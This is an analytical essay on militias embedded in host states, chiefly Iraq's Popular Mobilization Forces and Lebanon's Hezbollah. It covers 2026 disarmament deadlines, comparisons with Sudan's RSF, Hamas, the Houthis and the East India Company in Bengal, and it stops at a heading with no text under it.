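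5. The commission paid most fighters through an electronic card. Kataib Hezbollah preferred to pay its own in cash, through currency exchange offices.

The leaders used this power against rivals. In 2016 a representative of Sistani, whose followers had their own brigades, said that only 4,800 of the 14,500 salaries they expected had arrived. Around the same time, PMF administrators accepted 3,000 of the more than 20,000 recruits put forward by the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr's force.

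The finance ministry also could not tell whether the money reached real fighters. A married fighter earned about $922 a month, so 150,000 of them would have cost roughly $1.7 billion a year, about $900 million less than the 2020 budget. Weapons, support for dead fighters' families and reconstruction cost only about $165 million in 2019. Officers' pay and other costs may explain the rest, so the gap does not prove theft.

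The state's money could even strengthen the militia's authority over its ordinary fighters. A man in Nasiriyah whose sons served in the PMF told researchers that those who refused the PMF's orders would lose their government salary.

### A set of networks

Mansour says the PMF never became a single organization. Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, its de facto leader until his death in 2020, tried to give it one chain of command and one treasury. He admitted privately that even he could not control all of it.

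Some groups, such as Badr and Asaib Ahl al-Haq, have large followings but divided leaderships. Kataib Hezbollah's leaders are more united. After Muhandis's death, they quickly set up several new armed groups to avenge him, none officially connected to the PMF. One claimed that Kataib Hezbollah had given it 2,500 fighters.

The networks also extend into the rest of the state, often because one person holds two jobs. Abu Dergham al-Maturi led a PMF brigade while serving as deputy commander of the federal police. Kataib Hezbollah's political representative in Basra became head of a state petrochemical company. An economic officer from another brigade became a director-general in the communications ministry after one year in a junior post there.

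PMF-linked parties sometimes used force to claim a government post before the formal appointment. In Nineveh province, one such party wanted its candidate to run the education department. According to local sources, the candidate arrived with armed fighters and told the director to resign. The director refused, but the education ministry soon replaced him with the candidate.

The PMF's electoral bloc grew from 48 seats in parliament to about 60 in one week in September 2018, as deputies from other lists joined it. Its deputies then helped raise the PMF's budget by a fifth. PMF groups and political parties also divided up 26 wharves at Umm Qasr, Iraq's main port, under private agreements with the government.

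There is less evidence on the courts. In May 2021 police arrested Qasim Muslih, a PMF commander, on suspicion of ordering the murder of activists. Armed PMF fighters surrounded official buildings in Baghdad, and two weeks later the judiciary released him, saying it had no evidence against him. The judges may have been afraid, or the case may have been weak.

Much of what Mansour reports comes from unnamed sources, his examples date from 2020 or earlier, and unarmed parties use many of the same methods.

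### Paid units that refuse orders

The PMF's Brigade 30 recruits mainly from the Shabak, a minority in northern Iraq. After the war against the Islamic State, it held a profitable checkpoint on the road from Mosul to Erbil. In August 2019 Muhandis ordered the brigade to withdraw from the area, partly because he wanted to bring the checkpoint's income under central control. The brigade refused, and he agreed to a deal that let it keep the checkpoint.

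Brigade 30 was a registered unit of the armed forces, but it was disobeying the most powerful man in the PMF, so a prime minister could hardly have expected more obedience. Its income from the road also made it less afraid of losing its salaries.

The United States and some Iraqi leaders tried to get around such units by building up forces that would obey the government. The best was the Counter-Terrorism Service, which American troops had trained. In June 2020 it raided a Kataib Hezbollah base in Baghdad and arrested 14 men whom the government suspected of planning rocket attacks. Kataib Hezbollah's fighters then drove armed convoys into the center of the capital. Within days a judge had released all but one of the detainees, and Maliki, by then out of office, had helped settle the dispute.

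The Counter-Terrorism Service could carry out the raid successfully, but it had no deputies, directors-general or judges of its own to protect the result. Mansour counts sanctions, military strikes and the building of alternative security institutions among the policies that failed to reform the PMF. A rival force could match the militias' weapons without reducing their hold on budgets and appointments.

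### The deadlines of 2026

Zaidi, a multimillionaire, took office in May 2026. At first the militias seemed willing to cooperate. Arab News' *What do Iraq’s latest militia disarmament pledges really mean for state authority?* (2026) reported in June that Asaib Ahl al-Haq would leave the PMF and place its weapons under state control, following similar moves by Sadr's force and a smaller group, Kataib al-Imam. Several Iranian-backed groups had also indicated in 2025 that they were ready to disarm, and had not done so, according to Georgy and Rasheed (2026), in *Why is Iraq unable to disarm Iran’s militia allies?*

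In July, after meeting President Donald Trump at the White House, Zaidi pledged to disarm the militias by 30 September, the day the last troops of the US-led coalition were due to leave. By early August, new militia attacks had cast doubt on the pledge. Arab News' *Can Iraq rein in Iran-backed armed factions before Sept. 30 deadline?* (2026) called the attacks the first major test of his strategy. The factions rejected the date, and Zaidi began to negotiate.

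He described the result to The New York Times in September. Ynet's *Iraq PM gives Iran-backed militias until June 2027 to disarm and disband* (2026) summarizes the interview. The militias would stop their attacks for 90 days in return for assurances that American forces would not target them. They would then hand over their weapons and disband. Their members could join the PMF "as individuals", and the state would treat any group still operating under its own name as outlaws.

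On 1 October the Egyptian newspaper Veto quoted Zaidi as saying that the timetable for weapons outside state control would not run past 30 June 2027. Six weeks later, Shehadi (2026) reported in *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide* that one of his aides had said there was no deadline in 2026. This is consistent with the June target rather than another retreat, since the government had already given up the 2026 date in September.

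| Date | What was due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Militias disarmed, under the July pledge | Abandoned |
| 30 September 2026 | Announcement of a negotiated plan | Zaidi announced a timetable, but not every group accepted it |
| About 29 December 2026 | End of the 90-day truce, if it began on 30 September | The government and Kataib Hezbollah nearly fought in November |
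| 30 June 2027 | Weapons handed over and groups dissolved | Still the government's target |
| End of 2027 | The later date the militias asked for | Not in the government's timetable |

Kataib Hezbollah and another hard-line group, Harakat al-Nujaba, rejected disarmament. They say they need their weapons while foreign forces, including American troops and Turkish troops in the north, remain in Iraq. The Turkish presence gives them a reason to stay armed even after the coalition leaves. Iraqi security chiefs told Shehadi's newspaper, The National, that two militias were resisting for "personal interests".

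### Two bills, and where the weapons go

In August, Zaidi also asked for a draft bill to bring militia weapons under the state. *Iraqi PM seeks legal cover to bring Iran-backed militia weapons under state* (Mahmoud, 2026) described the request as a response to the approaching deadline. Eight days later, at a meeting with Badr's deputies, he promised to send parliament a law on the PMF, according to a statement carried by Veto. The cabinet approved a PMF bill on 29 September and referred it to parliament, according to the Iraqi television channel Alsumaria. It is unclear whether this bill includes the weapons rules he had requested.

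Critics of the PMF bill fear that it will make the force permanent. Aldroubi (2026), in *Iraq PMF law risks entrenching Iran-backed militias as parallel force*, reported that the bill could also complicate American demands for disarmament. Zaidi answers that the bill will fix the PMF's place under the commander-in-chief. But Law 40 linked the PMF to the commander-in-chief ten years earlier, so repeating this will not be enough. The bill would have to change who appoints commanders and who approves the payroll.

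The plan for the weapons has a similar weakness. *Who Holds the Keys to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces?* (Taqi, 2026) cites Iraqi sources close to the government who said the factions would surrender their arms only to the PMF Commission, under a proposal from the speaker of Iran's parliament. The government has not announced such an agreement, but its military spokesman confirmed that the weapons would go to the PMF, which he noted is legally a state institution. A militia could therefore officially disarm completely by transferring its rockets to a body that its own allies help run.

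Absorbing fighters one by one is a more serious idea, because the militias entered the PMF as whole units with their own commanders. If the state posts the members of one group to different brigades, their old leader will find it harder to call them out. But the result depends on who decides the postings. Iraq tried to integrate Badr into the interior ministry from 2004, and Mansour concludes that the ministry became a tool of Badr's networks, with little accountability in the process.

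### The standoff at Jurf al-Sakhar

The first real test came in November at Jurf al-Sakhar, a town south of Baghdad that Kataib Hezbollah had long controlled. Officials accused the group of running a network there that stole state oil worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the authorities made arrests. Kataib Hezbollah denied the accusation. On 16 November the government ordered the army to enter the town later that week (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iraq Orders Army to Enter Jurf al-Sakhar as Confrontation with Kataib Hezbollah*, 2026). Kataib Hezbollah refused to leave. Esmail Qaani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, reportedly flew to Baghdad to help prevent a battle (Gornall, *Standoff with Kataeb Hezbollah tests Iraq’s plan to disarm militias*, 2026).

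Shia politicians then brokered a compromise, and on 20 November government troops took up positions in the town center. Zaidi told them that "no flag shall fly higher than the Iraqi flag". Nazeh, Hameed and Abouhassira (2026) noted in *Iraqi security forces deploy in Iran-backed militia stronghold* that members of Kataib Hezbollah stood near their own flags as the soldiers arrived.

Accounts of the deal differ on what happens to these men. Nazeh and colleagues wrote that Kataib Hezbollah's members were expected to withdraw to other parts of Iraq. The Associated Press reported in *Iraqi government and militia reach compromise on group's stronghold* (2026), carried by Naharnet, that the new garrison would include PMF brigades with some Kataib Hezbollah fighters. Both can be true if most of the men leave and some stay in the PMF brigades.

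The government got its soldiers into a town that Kataib Hezbollah had threatened to defend, and it set up a headquarters there without a battle. But it needed the militia's consent, and apparently Iran's help, to send its own army into an Iraqi town. Kataib Hezbollah also kept its weapons under the agreement, and some of its men may have stayed in the town on state pay.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

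Such an arrangement ended much worse in Sudan. In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) out of the Janjaweed, militias that his government had used against rebels in the western region of Darfur. He wanted a force that could protect him from his own army. He put the force under the intelligence service, with Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, in command. A January 2017 law made the RSF part of the armed forces but answerable to the president.

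When mass protests threatened Omar al-Bashir's government in April 2019, Hemedti, who commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), joined the generals who overthrew Bashir. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, later removed the clause that made the RSF subject to the army's own law. A few weeks after that, in August, Hemedti became deputy chairman of the Sovereignty Council, Sudan's collective head of state. He did not depend on the Sudanese treasury, because he had money from gold mining and from sending fighters to Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

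In December 2022 the generals and civilian parties signed an agreement to return Sudan to civilian rule and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted to finish the merger in about two years and the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about whether Hemedti would answer to Burhan in the meantime. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023 and spread across much of the country. By 2025 the RSF had set up a rival government, so it was no longer working inside the state it had once helped to lead.

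Iraq's militias also want a later deadline for integration and a say in who will command them. But the RSF was a single force under one man, and it was strong enough to fight the army for the capital. The PMF's leaders compete with one another, and some have already promised to disarm, so they are less likely to go to war together. These divisions also make a settlement harder, because no PMF leader can sign an agreement that binds all the others. Sudan also had two generals competing to rule the country, so its war does not show that an integration deadline is enough to start one.

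### What legal status changes

When the state pays a movement's fighters, the movement no longer depends on its patron for wages. According to Khazali, Iran gave the paramilitaries who had emerged from Sadr's movement about $24 million a year in the mid-2000s, as well as training and equipment. Iraq's 2020 budget for the whole PMF was more than a hundred times that amount. Lebanon does not pay Hezbollah's fighters, so Hezbollah still needs Iran to pay them. But state pay does not seem to have made every Iraqi militia more independent of Iran. Kataib Hezbollah, which has had both Iraqi money and Iranian support, is among the groups that have claimed attacks on American forces in Gulf states since the war with Iran began.

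Legal status also protects the fighters. Their PMF identity cards get them through official checkpoints. A foreign air strike on their base is an attack on Iraq's armed forces, so no Iraqi government can easily welcome it. A prime minister who calls them an illegal militia has to justify paying them from the state budget.

In return, the state takes on more responsibility for what the militias do. Under the rules of attribution, Iraq would find it harder than Lebanon to disown an attack by its militias, because the PMF is legally part of its armed forces. Kataib Hezbollah can make Iraq's responsibility harder to establish by acting under its own name or that of a front group, because a court would have to decide whether the men were serving as PMF members at the time. Zaidi clearly feels the pressure, as Veto reported that he had dismissed the state's operations commander in Maysan province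 over militia attacks on Saudi Arabia from Iraqi soil.

That dismissal also shows the limits of his authority. He could remove an officer who had failed to prevent the attacks, but he had to negotiate to get Kataib Hezbollah's men out of one town. Law 40 gave the prime minister command of the PMF in 2016, but the militias' leaders kept it in practice because they chose the men, controlled the payroll and had other income if the state stopped paying. If Zaidi's plan works, former Kataib Hezbollah fighters will in July 2027 have commanders whom the government chose and can replace, and the finance ministry will have the fighters' names.

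## Why stay inside a state rather than take it over or leave it?

Khatib argued in 2021 that seizing the Lebanese state would have brought Hezbollah civil war, foreign isolation and blame for failing services, while its hybrid status gave it most of the power without those problems. Much of her argument has held up, but other governments have punished Lebanon for Hezbollah's influence anyway, and Hezbollah is now probably too weak to take over. Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen did seize power, which brought great suffering to the people they ruled. In an older case, the East India Company began with a similar division of power in Bengal but moved to direct rule after seven years.

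### Power without responsibility

Khatib's argument has four premises:

1. Hezbollah could have taken the state by force. It was in some ways stronger than the Lebanese army, and no other party had a militia to match it.
2. Lebanon's other communities would not have accepted this. They would have looked for foreign patrons to arm and fund them, which would have started another civil war.
3. Western governments that list Hezbollah as a terrorist organization would have treated Lebanon as a pariah and cut off aid. Iran, itself under sanctions, could not have replaced the money.
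4. As the sole authority, Hezbollah would have had to answer for services that the state could not provide. Since the protests of October 2019, the Lebanese had been blaming their rulers more openly.

From these she concludes that hybrid status suited Hezbollah best.

Her account also explains why Hezbollah did not simply become a political party. Its standing outside the Shia community came from fighting the Israeli occupation, so it could expect to lose that standing once Israel left. It needed a place in the state to stay relevant, but as an ordinary party it would have lost what set it apart.

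The arrangement suited Hezbollah, but Hezbollah may not have chosen it for these reasons. Nasrallah said publicly that he did not want to take over Lebanon, but he had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. Iran may also have preferred an army on Israel's border to a Lebanese government it would have to support.

### Could Hezbollah have seized the state?

In 2021 the first premise was reasonable, given how quickly Hezbollah had taken west Beirut in 2008. But holding a country is harder than seizing part of its capital, and Khatib herself thought Hezbollah could not have stayed in power after taking over by force.

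The premise that Hezbollah could take over Lebanon by force is much weaker now. Hezbollah lost its leader and thousands of fighters in the recent wars, and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria deprived it of logistical depth, according to the Belfer Center (2026). It can still fight, and The Badil's *Distorted State* describes both enemies and allies as stunned by its performance after March 2026. But it was fighting an invading army then, often in areas where its own constituents lived, whereas to rule Lebanon it would have to occupy Christian and Sunni cities.

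The Lebanese army might not be able to stop a takeover attempt. According to Cruise (2026), in *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street*, it has fewer than 80,000 personnel, who earn about 30 percent of what they did before 2019. Jacques Neriah, a former Israeli military intelligence official, warned in i24NEWS's *Lebanese army could fracture if ordered to confront Hezbollah* (2026) that the army could split.

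The Lebanese newspaper Nidaa al-Watan claimed in November 2026 that Hezbollah had planned such an attempt. Naharnet's *'Abducting ministers and attacking army'* (2026) summarizes the story, which relies on unnamed sources. Hezbollah supposedly met on the night of 21 October, before a cabinet session on the explosives truck. If so, the truck had already been stopped, although later reports date the seizure to November. If the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council, fighters would kidnap the ministers who had voted for it and fire on any soldiers who intervened. According to the newspaper, Prime Minister Salam learned of the threat and chose a military court instead.

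On 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council after all. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads for four days, but nobody kidnapped the ministers. The newspaper may have been wrong, or Hezbollah may have bluffed or changed its mind. In any case, it protested the decision and did not try to take over the state.

### What would a takeover have cost?

A takeover might have caused a civil war, since surveys suggest that few Lebanese outside the Shia community would have accepted Hezbollah's rule. A 2024 study by the research network Arab Barometer, reported in L'Orient Today's *Hezbollah a Shiite hero but not a national one*, found that 85 percent of Shia trusted Hezbollah, compared with 9 percent of Sunnis and Druze and 6 percent of Christians. In a 2025 Gallup survey, most people in the other communities wanted only the army to have weapons. That survey left out about a tenth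 of the population, including people in some areas under Hezbollah's strict control, so it probably understated national support for Hezbollah's arms.

Hezbollah's hybrid status did not fully protect Lebanon from sanctions. In April 2021, two months before Khatib's paper appeared, Saudi Arabia banned Lebanese fruit and vegetables, saying that smugglers used them to hide drugs. It extended the ban to all Lebanese goods after Lebanon's information minister criticized the Saudi war in Yemen. Newsday attributed the dispute to Saudi Arabia's rivalry with Iran and its displeasure at Hezbollah's influence.

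Before Saudi Arabia banned Lebanese imports, Lebanon's exports to the kingdom were worth about $100 million a year, according to an economist quoted in The National's *Saudi Arabia lifts Lebanese trade ban after nearly five years* (2026). i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia lifts five-year ban on Lebanese imports* puts them at $240 million for 2020. Farm exports to all the Gulf countries fell from about 200,000 tons a year to 77,000, according to Annahar's *Saudi Arabia reopens its market to Lebanese imports after five-year ban*. Saudi Arabia lifted the ban in June 2026, citing the Lebanese government's progress in rebuilding state institutions.

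Donors also attached conditions to their money. *No aid without reforms* (Wehbe, 2025) reports that they postponed a reconstruction conference in Paris because they wanted to see progress in disarming militias. Some help was still available, including a $250 million World Bank loan, but *World Bank must remain at Lebanon's side, Aoun pleads* (L'Orient Today) puts the cost of rebuilding after the 2024 war at $11 billion.

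Since October 2024, Lebanon has also been on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. This is weaker evidence because FATF's *grey list* (2026) does not name Hezbollah in its entry on Lebanon, and many of the failings it describes, such as poor records of who owns companies, could exist without any militia. The entry does call for closer monitoring of high-risk non-profit organizations, a demand that Annahar's *Lebanon remains on FATF grey list as reform gaps persist* connects to Hezbollah's lender, Al-Qard al-Hassan.

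Other governments have therefore imposed some of the consequences that Khatib associated with a takeover, though far from all. A hybrid actor can expect them to grow more severe as its influence over the host state becomes more obvious.

The 2022 election gives some support to the premise about blame. Mroue (2022), in *Hezbollah and allies lose parliamentary majority in Lebanese election*, reported that in the first election since the economy collapsed, all 13 of Hezbollah's candidates won while its coalition fell to 61 seats. Its partners took most of the losses, including the Free Patriotic Movement, whose founder was then president. Voters may have punished the people who held the most visible offices. But Christian voters could turn to a strong rival party, the Lebanese Forces, while Shia voters had no comparable choice. The partners' losses also hurt Hezbollah, because its power in parliament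 depended on them.

A party that took over would inherit very unpopular public services. In Arab Barometer's *Lebanon & the Regional Conflict* (2026), a survey from November 2025, only 12 percent of people were satisfied with the electricity supply and 10 percent with health care. A Hezbollah minister already ran the health ministry, so the movement already had some responsibility for services.

Hybrid status protects a movement even less from blame for a war it started. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that Lebanon's other leaders also benefit from Hezbollah's presence, because it gives them an excuse to put off reform. Each side can blame the other for the state's failures, so neither has much reason to repair the state.

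### Embed, take over or break away

An armed movement in this position has three main options. It can embed itself in the host state as a hybrid actor, take over the whole state, or break away with the territory it controls.

Breaking away would suit Hezbollah least. Its constituents live mainly in the south, the Bekaa and Beirut's southern suburbs, which do not form a single territory, and a separate Shia state would not have the international recognition that Lebanon has. Iraq's Kurdish parties tried to leave from a stronger position, since they already governed their own region. In September 2017 about 93 percent of voters there backed independence. No government recognized the result, and within a month Iraqi forces had taken the oil city of Kirkuk from the Kurds.

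The following numbers are invented. They give each option a value in points and subtract its costs.

| Option | Value of power | Lost aid, trade and public money | Services and blame | Expected cost of war | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embed | 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Take over | 100 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Break away | 50 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The expected cost of war after a takeover is a 50 percent chance of a war that would cost 80 points. Taking over brings the most power, but embedding has the highest net value. Three changes could alter that:

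- If the chance of war after a takeover fell below 25 percent, its expected cost would fall below 20 points, and taking over would be worth more than 40.
- If a rich patron replaced all the lost aid, trade and public money, taking over would be worth 45.
- If the host state began seizing the movement's weapons, the power gained by embedding might fall from 60 to 35. Embedding would then be worth only 15, less than taking over, although taking over would be no more attractive than before.

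The last change is similar to how Hezbollah reasoned, according to Nidaa al-Watan, when it concluded that an internal war would harm it less than facing the Judicial Council. But a state strong enough to seize weapons can probably also resist a takeover. If the chance of war rose to 60 percent, taking over would be worth 12.

The movement could also give up its army and become an ordinary party. If that were worth 18 points, it would now be the best choice. In this example, a government that wants the movement to disarm peacefully has to make a takeover less attractive before taking many of the weapons.

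### Three movements that chose differently

Amal is the closest example of a movement that became a party. The Century Foundation says Amal and Hezbollah took different paths because they faced different pressures. Some of that pressure probably came from their patrons. Syria could reward Amal with political office after the civil war, while Iran wanted Hezbollah to keep fighting Israel.

Amal's reliance on office affected its behavior in December 2026. It would lose much of its power if it left the government, whereas Hezbollah would still have an army. Amal's ministers objected to the decision on the explosives case but did not join Hezbollah's walkout. The Jerusalem Post's *Lebanese Parliament Speaker Nabih Berri distances himself from Hezbollah*, a Reuters report, cited two people who said Berri had faced a threat of American sanctions. A person familiar with his thinking said he would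 rather object through state institutions than in the street. "We will not leave the government," he said, according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026).

In January 2006 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, won 74 of the 132 seats in the parliament of the Palestinian Authority, which has limited self-rule in parts of the West Bank and then also governed Gaza. The United States and the European Union cut off direct aid to the new Hamas-led government, and Israel withheld taxes it collected for the Authority. In June 2007 Hamas drove the forces of its rival, Fatah, out of Gaza. President Mahmoud Abbas dismissed the Hamas-led government and appointed another in the West Bank, which kept foreign recognition.

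Hamas's takeover of Gaza therefore also separated the territory from the Authority, so Hamas faced the disadvantages of both taking over a state and leaving one. Israel, with Egypt's help, blockaded Gaza. Hamas still avoided some of the responsibility for governing, because a United Nations agency ran many of the schools and clinics and the Authority kept paying many of its employees there. In 2017 Hamas offered to hand over the administration of Gaza but not its weapons. Abbas said he would not accept an arrangement like Hezbollah's in Lebanon, and the deal collapsed.

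In July 2026 Hamas said it had dissolved its government to make way for a committee of technocrats. PBS News' *Hamas says it has dissolved its government in Gaza* reported that an Israeli official called this spin because Hamas's members were staying in their posts. At the end of the month, Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) reported a deal under which Hamas would also disarm. But a Hamas official said the group would take no steps to disarm before Israel withdrew. If Hamas gives up office and keeps its weapons, it will be closer to Hezbollah's position than it has been since 2007.

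The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement from northern Yemen, briefly tried a hybrid position. They took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014 and signed an agreement that left President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi in office but gave them a say in the next government. In January 2015 they put him under house arrest, and in February they announced they were dissolving parliament. Hadi escaped, and in March a coalition led by Saudi Arabia went to war to restore him.

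Much of what followed matches Khatib's prediction for Lebanon. The Houthis' opponents found foreign patrons, and other governments continued to recognize Hadi's government. In 2016 his government moved the central bank to the southern city of Aden, and many civil servants in Houthi areas stopped receiving regular pay. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from indirect causes such as hunger and disease.

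Yet the Houthis survived, and in December 2026 they were still exchanging attacks with Saudi Arabia. Civilians suffered most of the harm, so it did not force the movement from power. Khatib's argument applies best to a movement that cares about its constituents' losses, or at least depends on people who could abandon it.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company, an English trading company with its own army, once held a similar position in Bengal, a rich province of the Mughal Empire. In 1764 it defeated the emperor, Shah Alam II, and his allies at Buxar. The following year the emperor granted it the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect their revenue and administer civil justice. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year.

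The nawab, who governed Bengal in the emperor's name, was nominally still in charge of public order and criminal justice, but the Company had already made him give up most of his army and paid him a fixed allowance. Muhammad Reza Khan, an official the Company had chosen, ran much of the administration as deputy to both the nawab and the Company. Historians call this dual government.

The East India Company used Bengal's revenue to buy goods that it exported to Britain, so it needed to send less silver to India. Robert Clive, its governor in Bengal, wanted to keep the nawab's authority in public view so that French and Dutch traders could take their disputes to the nawab, and the Company could control the result without openly claiming to rule.

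The rains failed in 1769, and by 1770 Bengal was in famine. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died, which later writers took to mean about ten million people. Some modern estimates are closer to one million. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Its collectors used force, and one charge made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbors who had died or fled. The Company controlled the money that could have paid for relief, while the nawab, nominally responsible for order, had little money or power.

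The Company's directors in London were worried about their income and suspected that Reza Khan was keeping some of the revenue. In 1771 they ordered the Company to take over the collection openly. Hastings did so in 1772, using the Company's own officers, and moved the treasury from the nawab's capital, Murshidabad, to Calcutta. The Company also arrested Reza Khan on charges that included profiting from grain during the famine, but an inquiry acquitted him about two years later.

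Unlike Hezbollah, the Company had no constituency in the province and answered to shareholders abroad. It could also take over easily, because the nawab had no army to resist it and no foreign power was ready to punish it. Once it stopped trusting its deputies, it had less reason to keep them. Ruling through them had not protected its reputation either. Critics in Britain blamed the Company for the famine, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and put it under closer supervision.

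### How weak can the host state be?

Bengal's nawab was too weak to control the East India Company or to protect the people whose taxes it collected. Hezbollah has a similar problem, because it needs a Lebanese state that cannot command it but works well enough to keep foreign recognition, aid and trade.

Khatib writes that the Lebanese army has to stay weak for Hezbollah to justify its weapons. Hezbollah's enemies have helped keep the army weak. According to Brookings' *Lebanon between war and statehood*, the United States trained and equipped the army but was reluctant to supply weapons that could offset Hezbollah's advantage, because Israel objected.

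It is harder to keep the army weak without weakening the rest of the state. Khatib describes Hezbollah buying subsidized diesel in Lebanon and smuggling it into Syria, where it sold for about two-thirds more. A military officer told her this brought in around $300 million a month, which is hard to believe because it would be about five times what American officials then said Iran was giving the movement. But even a much smaller trade would have cost a nearly bankrupt government money it needed. Hezbollah had little reason to stop while other parties were also taking public money, since stopping might only have left more for them.

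A recovering state has not helped Hezbollah either. Trust in the government rose by 15 percentage points between early 2024 and November 2025, to 22 percent, and Arab Barometer credits Hezbollah's weakening with making political progress possible. Saudi Arabia reopened its market after the government announced plans to disarm the movement. In late 2025, Hezbollah and Amal demanded money for reconstruction in the next state budget. Hezbollah's constituents needed that money more than most, but the donors who could provide it wanted Hezbollah disarmed first.

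## Can the host state take its authority back?

Lebanon has taken back part of its authority. Since August 2025 its cabinet has ordered Hezbollah's disarmament, banned its military activity and sent the country's highest criminal court a case against 13 people accused of smuggling for Hezbollah. Hezbollah has failed to reverse any of these decisions, but the state has only partly enforced them. The army spent months clearing the area south of the Litani river, yet Hezbollah fought a ground war there in 2026. Hezbollah's military losses probably explain most of the state's gains. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) disarmed under easier conditions, because Britain could withdraw its troops as the IRA gave up its weapons, while Lebanon cannot make Israel withdraw.

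### The orders of August and September 2025

The ceasefire of November 2024 required Lebanon to dismantle unauthorized military sites, starting south of the Litani, but was vague about the rest of the country. Hezbollah said its obligations applied only south of the river, while Israel and the United States said they covered all of Lebanon.

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet adopted the broader reading. It gave the army until the end of the month to write a plan that would leave only state forces with weapons by the end of the year. Hairsine (2025) reported in *Lebanon wants army plan to disarm Hezbollah by end of year* that the decision followed heavy American pressure. Two days later the cabinet approved the aims of a paper by the US envoy Tom Barrack. These included a gradual end to Hezbollah's armed presence, but also an Israeli withdrawal, a halt to Israeli air strikes and the release of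 Lebanese prisoners.

The Shia ministers, including the independent Fadi Makki, left before the second decision. Makki said he could not take such a decision "in the absence of a key component from the discussion", according to Naharnet's *Cabinet approves US paper, Shiite ministers walk out*. With no Shia minister in the room, Hezbollah had its strongest case that the decision broke the power-sharing pact. The information minister, Paul Morcos, insisted that the pact was not an issue, according to L'Orient Today's *Cabinet adopts 'objectives' laid out in US proposal for Hezbollah disarmament* (2025), and the decision stood.

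Hezbollah said it would treat the order to disarm "as if it did not exist". The pro-Hezbollah newspaper al-Akhbar suggested that Hezbollah and Amal might withdraw their four ministers or call a vote of no confidence, but the ministers kept their posts. Four resignations could not have brought down the government, and the 27 Shia deputies could not have won a vote in the 128-seat parliament without allies.

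On 5 September the army presented its plan, and all five Shia ministers walked out again. The cabinet kept the text secret. According to *Lebanon*, a briefing by Security Council Report, which follows the UN Security Council, the army would start south of the Litani, then move north to the Awali river, on to Beirut and the Bekaa, and finally cover the whole country. Full deployment reportedly depended on adequate resources and an Israeli withdrawal.

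The cabinet "welcomed" this plan instead of adopting it. L'Orient Today's *Monopoly on arms* (2025) reported that people close to Hezbollah took the wording to mean that the army would not carry out the plan for now, and that the cabinet had effectively shelved its year-end deadline. Only the first phase had a date, about three months away. The cabinet also ordered "containment", which meant that nobody could move or use weapons held elsewhere, and that the army would stop recognizing passes issued to Hezbollah fighters, which had apparently let them through army checkpoints.

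### What the first phase achieved

In *Achieving the Objectives of the First Phase of the Army’s Disarmament Plan* (2026), a statement dated 8 January, the Lebanese Army announced that it controlled the area south of the Litani except for the places Israel occupied. Soldiers were still clearing tunnels and unexploded munitions. The army said Israeli attacks and the late delivery of promised equipment had slowed its work.

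Israel called this encouraging but "far from sufficient" and said Hezbollah was rearming faster than the army was disarming it, according to Newsday (2026). Hezbollah sided with the army, declaring that Lebanon had "fulfilled what is required", according to Shafaq News' *Hezbollah confirms ceasefire terms implemented South of the Litani River* (2026). With that position, Hezbollah could argue that it owed nothing more.

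In mid-February the government gave the army at least four months for the second phase of disarming Hezbollah, north of the Litani River. Hezbollah rejected the timetable the next day, according to MCAC's *Hezbollah rejects disarmament plan and government’s four-month timeline* (2026). Two weeks later the group opened fire on Israel.

The war that followed cast doubt on the first phase as well. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) described heavy fighting between Israeli troops and Hezbollah in Bint Jbeil and Khiam, both south of the Litani. Either fighters and weapons had stayed in the area or Hezbollah had brought them back within weeks. The army had never claimed to have found everything, and it could not search land that Israel held. But the first phase must have removed less than the January announcement suggested.

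### The ban of March 2026

On 2 March, hours after Hezbollah fired its first rockets, the cabinet banned all of the group's military and security activity and told it to surrender its weapons and confine itself to politics. Salam ordered the army and security agencies to prevent any further launches. A source close to the government said that two Amal ministers and one Hezbollah minister had approved the decision, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet bans Hezbollah military activities, demands group to hand over arms*. The claim comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits reports that most of Hezbollah's politicians had not known the attack was coming.

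The arrests began within two days. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hezbollah Pressure on Military Court Undermines Lebanon’s Weapons Ban* reported that security forces had caught about 30 people linked to Hezbollah with rifles, pistols and grenades as they fled the bombing alongside civilians. The military court fined three Hezbollah members about $10 each, although people convicted of similar offenses usually spend at least a month in prison. Judicial sources blamed pressure from Hezbollah for the light sentences. The prosecutor appealed, and the justice minister referred one of the judges for investigation.

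In April another military judge released two men on bail of about $1,120 after soldiers had caught them with heavy artillery. L'Orient Today's *Two remaining Hezbollah members held over weapons charges released* (2026) concluded that no Hezbollah members seemed to be left in custody. The security agencies had struggled to identify the people launching rockets, and Hezbollah kept attacking into June. The ban had led to the arrest of some armed men at checkpoints but had hardly affected the war.

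The cabinet's March order changed Hezbollah's legal position. Earlier governments had endorsed the resistance, or at least the right to resist, so an officer who stopped a weapons shipment risked defying his own government. An officer who stopped one after March could cite the order.

### Agreements that Hezbollah did not sign

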